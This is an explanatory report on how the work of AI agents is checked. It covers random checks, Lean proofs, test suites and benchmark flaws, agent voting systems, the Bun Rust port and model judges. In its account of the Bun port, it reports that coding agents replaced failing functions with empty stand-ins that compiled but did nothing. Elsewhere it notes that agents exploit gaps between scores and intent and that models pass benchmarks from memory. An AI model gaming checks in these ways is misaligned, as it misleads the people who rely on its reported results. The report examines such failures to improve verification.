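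Some checks use random numbers instead of a certificate. Suppose an agent multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns C. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test that can detect a wrong C without repeating the multiplication. The checker picks a list r of n random numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result, and accepts C if the answer equals Cr.

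A correct C always passes, because A(Br) = (AB)r. Let D = AB − C. A wrong C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is d × rⱼ plus a sum that depends only on the other numbers in r. If those other numbers are fixed, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes entry i by d, so it can be zero for at most one of the two values. A wrong C therefore fails for at least half of all possible lists r.

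For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the agent returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the checker catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the checker misses it. Of the four possible choices of r, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) reveal the error, so the chance of a miss is exactly one half.

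If a product is wrong, the chance that twenty runs with fresh random lists all miss it is at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. Each run takes about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for ordinary matrix multiplication. For n = 1,000, twenty runs take 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. For n = 10,000, they take less than a hundredth as many as the original calculation. Below about n = 60, repeating the original calculation takes fewer multiplications than the check.

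Repeated runs of this test remain equally effective, unlike Han's correlated gates, because a wrong product has at most a 1/2 chance of passing each run, whatever mistake the generator made. This guarantee requires that the generator can't predict r. It also requires exact arithmetic, because rounding forces the checker to tolerate small differences.

Even a random check saves little work on Wei's 900-digit sum, because any full check has to read the digits, and adding takes little more work than reading. A check can save more on multiplication, since multiplying two 900-digit numbers by the school method takes 810,000 single-digit multiplications. A checker can divide both numbers and the claimed product by a random nine-digit prime, multiply the first two remainders, and see whether the result leaves the same remainder as the product. Any given wrong product passes this check for fewer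 than 225 of the roughly 45 million nine-digit primes, so the chance that one check misses the error is less than 1 in 200,000.

### Is checking easier than producing in general?

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post that drew a long debate, John Wentworth argues that examples such as equations and passwords mislead people into thinking that checking is generally easier than generating. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The belief that P and NP differ therefore supports only the claim that checking is easier than generating among those problems.

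Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that stops is trivial, but no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops. His explanation is that the generator can choose a single convenient case, while the checker has to work on every possible input, including inputs an adversary chose to fool it. He argues that, for the same reason, writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's software is secure.

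One commenter replied that people who delegate work can refuse whatever they find unclear. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is barely over can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring precisely. Someone who asks for a program that stops can reject any program whose behaviour is hard to determine. Wentworth answered that this works for borderline cases but less well against an adversary, who will look for work that seems clearly acceptable but isn't.

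Several others objected that Wentworth's generator supplies only a program, while verifying in complexity theory means checking a proof. If the generator must also prove that the program stops, the checker can reject any proof that is too hard to follow. Many programs need hardly any proof, because a program with no loops or recursive calls always stops.

Another commenter suggested semiprimes, numbers that are the product of two primes, as a better counterexample. Anyone can make one by multiplying two large primes, but recognising one seems to require factoring it. The difficulty again disappears if the generator includes the two primes, since programs can quickly test whether a number is prime. The objection therefore works well wherever the generator can attach evidence, but not for claims that something is absent. One commenter gave the example that even an honest planner would struggle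 to show that a plan contains no hidden harmful message.

Participants then debated whether a second AI system could look for such hidden problems. The commenter who had proposed sending unclear work back argued that it is hard to tell whether code has a security flaw, but easy to verify a correct claim that a particular flaw exists. Another participant pointed out that finding and fixing one flaw after another never shows that none remain. Wentworth also doubted that flaws are always easy to recognise once somebody points them out. People who failed to recognise a flaw would mostly not notice their mistake, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that this never happens.

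The commenter replied to Wentworth that such disputes can be settled in software, because someone who claims a flaw can demonstrate it by attacking the running system. The commenter had also looked at entries from the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once shown them. This is a reasonable argument for asking checkers to report specific flaws with evidence, because a second checker can test each report with little effort. But work with no reported flaws is only as trustworthy as the search for them, and the share of flaws that the search misses is again a false-accept rate.

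Checking can also lose its advantage over finding when there is no adversary. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compared finding true statements about a program with checking proposed ones, and proved that the two problems are equivalent when the set of possible statements is finite. Their result concerns what can be computed at all. Finding may still take much more computation than checking, since a finder might have to run the checker on every candidate.

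### Slow, expensive, subjective and adversarial tasks

Tasks can be hard to check for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) separates tasks with no objective standard, such as judging a poem, from tasks that take either little or a lot of effort to check. It is useful to divide the high-effort tasks further, because checking some of them only takes time, while others involve someone who wants the check to fail.

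| Why checking is hard | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Slow: the deciding facts don't exist yet | A diet's long-term effects, a forecast | Waiting, or a quicker measurement that predicts the outcome |
| Expensive: the facts exist, but gathering them takes time or expertise | Checking every claim in an essay | More reviewers, tests, evidence attached to the work |
| Subjective: people reasonably disagree about quality | The beauty of a painting | Asking the people who will use the result |
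| Unclear goal: nobody has specified what counts as success | A request to "improve" a report | Writing a better specification |
| Adversarial: the producer gains if an error gets through | Code from an untrusted contributor | Restricting what the producer may submit, gathering independent evidence |

Slow tasks eventually have a ground truth. A company can judge a strategy memo better after six months, once some of its predictions have come true or failed. That helps the company measure how good its checkers are, but it comes too late to help decide whether to accept the memo. Adding reviewers can often reduce the delay when a task takes a lot of work to check, but it can't make the outcome of a slow task arrive sooner.

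For a subjective task, the false-accept rate may have no clear meaning, because no fact determines which outputs are wrong. Developers can still measure how often a checker agrees with the intended users. An adversarial task usually has a ground truth, but past measurements of the checker may not apply. Rajput and colleagues found that a checker's false-accept rate rose with the generator's ability, even though no generator was trying to deceive the checker. A generator that searches for the checker's mistakes could raise the rate much further.

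*Easy To Hard Discipline Academic Careers Paths*, an essay about scholars, gives a longer list of what makes work easier to judge, including fast feedback, easy replication and measurement, less dependence on interpretation, and fewer sources with a reason to deceive. The essay recommends that scholars prove themselves on easily judged problems before moving on to harder ones. Developers could introduce agents to new work in the same order, but an agent's success on easily checked tasks is only indirect evidence of how it will do on tasks that are harder to check.

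### Preparing the check and asking for evidence

Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. With an answer key, checking the answer to a competition math problem is trivial. Reading a program to see whether it works is tedious, but running it against a good set of tests, as the programming-practice site LeetCode does, is quick. VeriMAP's planner applies the same idea when it writes checks before the executor starts.

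Preparation is worthwhile only if the system reuses it. If writing tests takes ten hours, running them takes almost no time, and reviewing a solution by hand takes one hour, the tests save time after about ten solutions. A single attempt at a one-off assignment rarely justifies that much preparation, but a system that generates a hundred attempts can run the tests on all of them. Some answer keys also remain incomplete. Wei gives the example of a request to name a Dutch soccer player. A list of famous players can confirm many correct answers but may omit others.

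A detailed key can also show progress that a pass-or-fail verdict misses. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving successive generations of models the same research task, reproducing an experiment, and scoring their attempts on 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. All three attempts by GPT-5.6 largely reproduced the experiment. According to the author, the task would have looked unsuitable for automatic rewards in 2023 because the models' outputs were so poor. How easy a task seems to check therefore depends partly on how good the attempts are and how finely the key divides the work.

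Another way to make checking easier is to require a certificate with the answer. An agent that reports a total from company accounts can return the rows it added, so that a program can look them up and add them again. An agent that answers from documents can give the passage behind each claim. A mathematical agent can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step, although the program can't check whether the theorem expresses what the user meant.

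A certificate supports only the claim it covers, so having a retrieved paragraph behind each answer didn't prevent the search for Sebastian Cabot from failing. Similarly, the accounts agent could correctly add the rows it included but leave others out. To catch that, the checker needs a rule for which rows belong in the total.

Developers can also limit the generator to outputs that are easy to check. One participant in the debate about Wentworth's post mentioned that most websites don't let users write HTML, because it is hard to verify that a piece of HTML is harmless. These sites offer a simpler format such as Markdown, which is less flexible but makes it much easier to ensure that the content is safe.

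*"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell* (Husain, 2026) extends this reasoning to users of AI products. Husain argues that if developers find an output hard to verify, users often will too, and may have to redo the work to check it. He advises developers to make outputs easy to verify before they build evaluations. Developers, model judges and users can all check a result more easily if it shows its sources and intermediate figures.

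### Splitting the work into steps

Long tasks are difficult because small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes all 100 steps of a task correctly only 36.6% of the time. Splitting the task lets the system check each step before the next one builds on it. If a step isn't easy to check, several agents can attempt it and vote on the result.

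Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this approach to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, with a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models usually failed beyond five or six disks, which need at most 63 moves.

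In MAKER, each agent makes one move. It receives the strategy for the whole puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns its move and the resulting position. Other calls to the same model attempt the same move, and voting continues until one answer leads every other by k votes. Suppose each vote is correct with probability p, and every wrong vote goes to the same alternative, which is the worst case. Then the correct answer wins with probability

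1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The chance of getting all s steps right is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power s. For a million steps, a 1% error rate per vote and a required lead of three votes give a success rate of about 36%. Requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%. With a 0.1% error rate, a lead of three is enough for 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at a 1% error rate, a task a hundred times as long needs a lead about one vote larger.

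The number of steps each agent handles matters much more. If one agent handled 1,000 steps with 99% accuracy on each, only about one attempt in 23,000 would be entirely correct, so the system would need a great many attempts before two correct ones agreed. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per agent. With one step per agent, the cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

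In tests on sampled moves to choose a model for MAKER, the reasoning model o3-mini had the lowest error rate, but GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller non-reasoning model, had the lowest projected cost among the commercial models. With GPT-4.1 mini and a lead of three votes, MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most moves took three valid votes, but one took 18 rounds.

The voting worked partly because the model rarely repeated its errors on the same move. When Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, some moves had much higher error rates than others for no apparent reason. To reduce repeated errors, MAKER discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Roughly 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about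 0.1% of shorter ones. Without these filters, many more moves got two wrong votes in the first two rounds than if the errors had been independent.

For this kind of voting to work, the correct answer must be more likely than any single wrong one on every step, because a model with high average accuracy may still usually fail on a particular step. Errors must be largely independent. The system must recognise when two answers are the same, which is easy for a puzzle move but harder for a paragraph. Somebody must also know how to split the task into steps.

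The Towers of Hanoi satisfies these conditions unusually well. The steps are nearly uniform, and the researchers gave every agent the strategy, so the experiment tested whether agents could follow instructions, not whether they could plan. The researchers also knew the correct answer to every step in advance, which let them measure p. A short program could have solved the puzzle or checked every move, which they partly acknowledge when discussing the criticism that code can solve it. The result is good evidence that voting can control errors over a very long chain of steps, but weaker evidence that people can turn most long tasks into such chains. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early experiments in which agents also vote on how to split up large multiplications.

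*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical study, treats MAKER as an example of the general principle that small steps combined with cross-checks can keep errors near a low floor, even in long chains. It notes that MAKER's voting matches the theory only in structure, because the theory concerns sound checks and votes are only probably right. The theory doesn't cover debate between agents, since an agent can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

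Lyzr's Six Sigma Agent (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to business tasks such as checking invoices and routing customer complaints. A planner splits the task into small actions, and five agents attempt each one, using GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. Software groups answers with similar meanings. If the largest group has at least 60% of the votes, a language model picks the best answer from it. Otherwise, the system adds agents, up to 13.

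Patel and colleagues claim that this reduces an error rate of 5% per action to 3.4 per million, the standard that gives the system its name. The figure appears to come from a formula rather than a count of errors, because they write in their appendix that the defect rates follow directly from the binomial formula, which gives the chance that most of a group of independent voters are wrong. For 13 voters, that formula gives about 1 per million, whereas 3.4 per million is the target.

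The system's voting rule wouldn't achieve the target even if errors were independent. It brings in more agents only when the first five disagree enough, so it accepts a wrong answer that has a large majority. With a 5% error rate, four or five of the first five voters are wrong about 30 times per million. If those voters all give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case the binomial formula assumes, the system returns that answer without using 13 agents.

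Correlated errors make the gap much larger. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families, far below the 0.39 that Kohli measured on a different kind of task. Under Patel and colleagues' formula for correlated errors, even 0.08 allows an error rate of about 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. That would still be about twelve times lower than a single cheap model's rate, but more than a thousand times higher than the claimed rate. Solving their formula for 13 voters shows that the design tolerates correlations only up to about 0.00005, not the 0.99 they state.

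The voting records also suggest that some actions were much harder than others. If every vote had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, at least two of the first five votes would be wrong on about 2% of actions. But Patel and colleagues report contested votes on 8% of actions in financial processing, 12% in customer support and 14% in contract analysis. Some votes may have been contested because the software failed to group correct answers together, and others because of real ambiguity, such as whether a security problem is "critical" or merely "high". They found that voting failed when a task was ambiguous or required specialist knowledge that none of the agents had. In those cases, splitting the work further adds votes but doesn't help the system tell which answer is right.

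## What do proofs, tests and numerical scores guarantee?

A vote among agents fails when most of them make the same mistake. A proof checker, test suite or numerical scorer can still reject the shared answer, because its result comes from running a program, not from another agent's opinion. All three often need little enough compute to run on every attempt. But each checks work against a formal approximation of what people want, such as a theorem written in code or a list of test cases, so a pass shows only that the work satisfies that approximation.

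### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematics in a language precise enough for a computer to check. Lean, the proof assistant OpenAI has used for its recent results, treats each statement as a type (a description of a kind of object) and each proof as an object of that type. Checking a proof means confirming that the object has that type.

A proof of "if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true" is a function that turns any proof h of "p and q" into a proof of "q and p". The rules for "and" let the function extract from h a proof of p, written h.1, and a proof of q, written h.2. The function returns the pair (h.2, h.1). The checker computes that h.2 has type q and h.1 has type p, so the pair has type "q and p", as the theorem requires. The checker would reject the pair (h.1, h.2) because it has type "p and q".

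Longer proofs consist of many steps of this sort, and a small program with fixed rules, the kernel, checks all of them. Other parts of Lean search for proofs, and a language model may write whole files, but nobody has to trust these tools because the kernel checks everything they produce. A generator can therefore make any number of wild guesses without raising the false-accept rate. Unlike Freivalds' test for matrix products, the kernel doesn't depend on chance, so a false proof can get through only if the kernel or the computer has a fault.

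If a proof passes the checker, the formal statement follows from the axioms that the proof uses. An author can add an axiom or assume a step without proving it, but Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, so a program can detect both.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel can't determine whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. For example, the unproved twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Formally, for every number n there is a larger number p such that p is prime *and* p + 2 is prime.

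Suppose someone instead writes that *if* p is prime, then p + 2 is prime. For any n, p = 2n + 4 is an even number greater than 2, so it isn't prime and the condition after "if" is false. The altered statement is therefore true and takes a few lines to prove. The kernel would accept the proof, even though it proves nothing about twin primes. Lean's conventions can cause similar errors. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may change its meaning.

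Mistakes in formal statements matter most when the problems are hard. Suppose a system attempts 1,000 open problems, and 1% of the formal statements contain a mistake that makes them easy to prove. If the system proves all ten of those and 5% of the rest, the kernel accepts about 60 proofs, and ten of them (17%) prove the wrong thing. Running the kernel again doesn't help, because it checks the proof against the same wrong statement each time. Somebody has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. That is usually far less work than reading the proof, though it takes an expert when the definitions are unfamiliar.

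A formal proof can also differ from the written one. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) announced a solution to the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, with both a written proof and a Lean version. According to TechSpot, the system took 88 hours and coordinated up to 10,000 agents. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct.

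A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the problem is unlikely to be fatal, because the Lean code does seem to reflect a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is probably still true, but the Lean check doesn't support the argument in the paper, which mathematicians are trying to understand. This single case doesn't show how common such mismatches are.

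### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. On average, each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, but OpenAI warned that some results without them could contain errors.

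OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The cause was a sign error that invalidated a central argument and, with it, a construction that two other manuscripts relied on, according to the Argentine news site Infobae (*Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have started by announcing the manuscripts that had been verified in Lean.

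About 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that nobody has checked in Lean, which are the majority. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve.

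That list would help outsiders judge the unformalized proofs. The 372 families came from about 4,000 problems, so roughly one problem in eleven led to a published result. If the model also wrote plausible but wrong proofs for many of the others, the reliability of the unformalized results depends on how well those proofs were filtered out. The kernel checked the formalized results, so the number of failed attempts hardly matters for them.

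A formal proof doesn't show whether a result is worth having. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, of which one had a Lean proof. Without Lean, specialists need time to establish even correctness. When OpenAI released its attempts at ten research-level problems in February, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems was hard to establish without expert review.

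### Tests sample behaviour

Most software has no formal proof, so developers rely on tests. A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, far too many to try.

If test inputs were a random sample of what users do, passing them would be strong evidence. A program that fails on a share f of inputs passes n random tests with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, this probability is below 5% when f is above about 0.3%, so a program that passes all 1,000 very likely fails on less than 0.3% of uses. But developers write tests for the cases they think of, often after a particular bug, and the remaining bugs tend to be in cases they didn't think of.

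Tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from real fixes to open-source Python projects. The model receives the problem report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the model has not seen. The original developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that is also correct.

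OpenAI knew of this problem when it created the benchmark in 2024, so it had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept 500. Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited in depth. OpenAI's model o3 had not solved these tasks consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

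In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task didn't mention. One task asks for a change that lets a diagram-drawing tool read type hints in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, the name the original developer chose, so a working patch that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task didn't ask for. A task from SymPy, an algebra library, describes one bug, but the original patch fixed three, and the tests check all three. A further 5.1% had other problems.

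The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to tasks that a strong model struggled with, where flaws are most likely. It amounts to 82 flawed tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the share of flawed tasks at 5% to 10%, partly because every task comes from a fix that the project's maintainers accepted. Their acceptance shows that the original fix was good, but not that the tests would accept a different good fix.

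A model may also pass a public benchmark from memory. Every model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's reasoning included details of the release that introduced the parameter.

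OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later retracted that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, confirmed 200 as broken, or 27.4% of all the public tasks. A separate review with five engineers per task counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

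This audit also found tests with gaps that let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. Such gaps produce false accepts, while overly strict tests produce false rejects, and both probably affected the published scores. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least 56 of them, and if 249 are broken, at least 105. It could have passed them because the tests were too weak or because it guessed or remembered what they required.

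### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

A patch can pass good tests and still be unwelcome to a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 patches. Five models wrote the patches, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

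The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches without knowing which patches people had written. They accepted only 68% of these, although the projects had accepted all of them at the time. To adjust for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores on average, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

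Some maintainers objected that a patch had poor style or didn't follow the project's standards, and others that it broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Only the last two are failures of correctness, so the study doesn't imply that half of all passing patches are wrong. But counting a patch as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to acceptable gave nearly the same result, which suggests that most objections weren't trivial.

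METR's study design put the agents at a disadvantage in some ways. The maintainers couldn't run the usual automated checks, and the agents had one attempt with no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise their patches after review. Other choices helped the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files from the patches and told maintainers to ignore missing tests. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems with the patches. Newer models may also do better, although METR found weak evidence that acceptance rates had been rising more slowly than test scores.

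METR found a correct but rejected patch on only one of 27 tasks. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which checked whether a task's tests would reject some correct patch. METR checked whether particular rejected patches were correct, and a model may write a wrong patch for a task whose tests are also unfair. METR's sample was also small and not limited to the hardest tasks.

### Numerical scores

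A numerical scorer measures a property of an output, such as a program's running time or a shape's size. Scores suit searches like AlphaEvolve's work on the hexagon problem. A good score on such a problem can prove that a solution of that quality exists, but only if the calculation is sound.

Rounding is one source of error. Computers usually store about 16 significant digits, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3. A scorer that requires exact equality would reject some correct candidates, so programmers allow a small tolerance. A search can then find candidates that pass only because of the tolerance.

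Suppose the task is to fit four disks of radius 1 into the smallest possible square. The best square has a side of 4, with neighbouring centres 2 apart. If the scorer tolerates overlaps of up to 0.01, the centres can be 1.99 apart, and the scorer will accept a square with a side of 3.99, which is too small to hold the disks without overlap. The error is small, but records for packing problems can differ by much less.

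The scorer can avoid the problem by repairing each candidate before measuring it. It finds the smallest distance d between any two centres and multiplies all the centres' coordinates by 2/d. This removes the overlaps and returns the side to 4, so the false gain disappears. Another remedy is interval arithmetic, which replaces each rounded number with an interval certain to contain the true value. The scorer then accepts two disks only if the lower limit of the distance between their centres is at least 2.

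Checking at sample points causes a different error. Suppose a candidate function must stay below 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, and the scorer checks 1,001 evenly spaced points. The function 5 sin²(1000πx) equals zero at every one of those points but reaches 5 between them. More points would catch this function but might miss another. A better scorer also uses a limit L on how steep the function can be. No position is more than 0.0005 from a checked point, so the function can't exceed its highest checked value by more than 0.0005L. Here L is about 15,700, which guarantees only that the function stays below about 7.9, so the scorer would reject it.

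A scorer's errors matter more when a system searches through many candidates. Even if the errors are random and average out to zero, the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates is likely to have an error in its favour. A system can use a fast, approximate scorer during the search and then apply a slow, exact one to the few best candidates. The exact scorer prevents false records, but it can't recover good candidates that the fast one discarded. Exact arithmetic also doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing, and agents sometimes deliberately look for differences between what a score measures and what it is meant to measure.

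### Porting Bun

A strong test suite can let many agents work on one large project with little supervision. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, ported its 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, in 11 days using about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 agents running at once. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an unreleased Anthropic model, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

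Zig leaves memory management to the programmer, and many of Bun's bugs came from using memory after releasing it or forgetting to release it. Rust's compiler rejects code that uses memory after releasing it, except in sections that the programmer marks as unsafe. After the port to Rust, about 4% of the code was in such sections, mostly where Bun connects to C and C++ libraries. The compiler's guarantee against using released memory covered the rest.

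In each workflow, one agent wrote a change, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. Each reviewer saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning. In one case, the writer passed a block of memory to a C library. The library would release it later, but Rust would also release it immediately. The code compiled, but a reviewer noticed that the library would use the memory after Rust had released it.

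When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

The main check on behaviour was Bun's existing test suite. It is written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so it could run unchanged against the Rust version. On one Linux system, it contained 60,624 tests and made almost 1.4 million comparisons. Within two days of the first full run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once all the tests passed on six platforms, after confirming that the tests were really running. The agents had not deleted or skipped any tests. At public prices, the model use up to the merge would have cost about $165,000.

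One test expected an error when Bun read a file with 25,000 nested tables. It failed because the new Rust version used less memory and read the file successfully.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions, where something that had worked before broke. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the condition inside an `assert` statement, but the Rust compiler removes the equivalent statement from release versions. One such statement also updated a list of files, so the feature worked in the debug version and broke in the release version.

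Another regression came from a placeholder number that an agent never replaced with the correct one. It reduced the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached. The smaller limit also exposed a mistake that the agents had copied from the original code. A test suite built around an existing program can't be expected to reveal mistakes that the program's developers never noticed.

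Sumner has fixed all 19. Since the merge, the team has run 100 billion generated inputs through the parts of Bun that read files, which led to around 15 further fixes. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code now uses the Rust version. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) found evidence for this in the installed program, which contains the names of 563 Rust source files.

### Building a C compiler

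*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a similar experiment from February 2026, but with a program that the agents wrote from scratch. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions that a processor can run. The work took about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler could build Linux 6.9 for three families of processor.

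Each agent chose its own task, without an orchestrator, and claimed it by adding a file to a shared folder so that the others would choose something else. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and feedback, because the checker had to be "nearly perfect" or the agents would solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites and wrote scripts that tried to build open-source programs.

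This arrangement let agents work in parallel as long as there were many separate failures, because each agent could take a different one. But the Linux kernel was a single large task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. The system compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in the new compiler's files. If it failed, the agent could move some of those files to GCC and try again. With one bad file among 1,000, halving the suspects each time would find it in about ten builds. Different agents could therefore look for different bugs. The method is less effective when two files work separately but fail together, so Carlini had to add another technique to find such pairs.

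The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites, but it was less complete than that score implies. Near the end of the project, new features often broke existing ones, even after Carlini added automatic checks to prevent this. One stage of starting Linux on x86 processors allows at most 32 kilobytes of code. The compiler produced more than 60, so it calls GCC for that stage. Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, still had bugs.

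Most of the tests did not measure the compiler's other shortcomings. The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini considers the Rust code reasonable but well below an expert's standard. According to Willison, the compiler designer Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed, but thought it resembled a competent textbook implementation more than an experimental research compiler. Carlini was uneasy about how easily people see tests pass and assume the job is done.

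## How well do AI models check the work of other AI models?

Most tasks have neither a formal statement nor a set of test cases. No program can determine whether a contract summary omits an important clause, or whether an informal proof of an unsolved problem is sound, so developers often use a model to judge such work.

The judge's prompt contains the task, the work to check and usually a rubric, which is a list of grading criteria. It also specifies the form of the verdict, which can be a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two pieces of work. Ordinary code then reads the verdict from the judge's reply.

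AI judges often give scores that are close together. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* reports one judge's scores for 180 recorded runs, five attempts at each of 36 tasks. Of the 180 scores, 139 were between 0.45 and 0.55, and on 14 tasks the top two scores differed by less than 0.02. A system that picks the highest-scoring attempt on such a task may be choosing almost at random.

### Agreement with people and with the facts

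Zheng and colleagues established the use of model judges in 2023. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Zheng's team found that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but that judges tended to favour longer answers, their own answers and answers in a particular position.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges from nine companies in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, a set of paired answers that human experts had compared, the judges agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of pairs, excluding ties. Newer judges did little better than older ones, with GPT-5.4 scoring 83.6% and GPT-4o 83.2%. Experts probably disagree with one another too often for any judge to score much higher.

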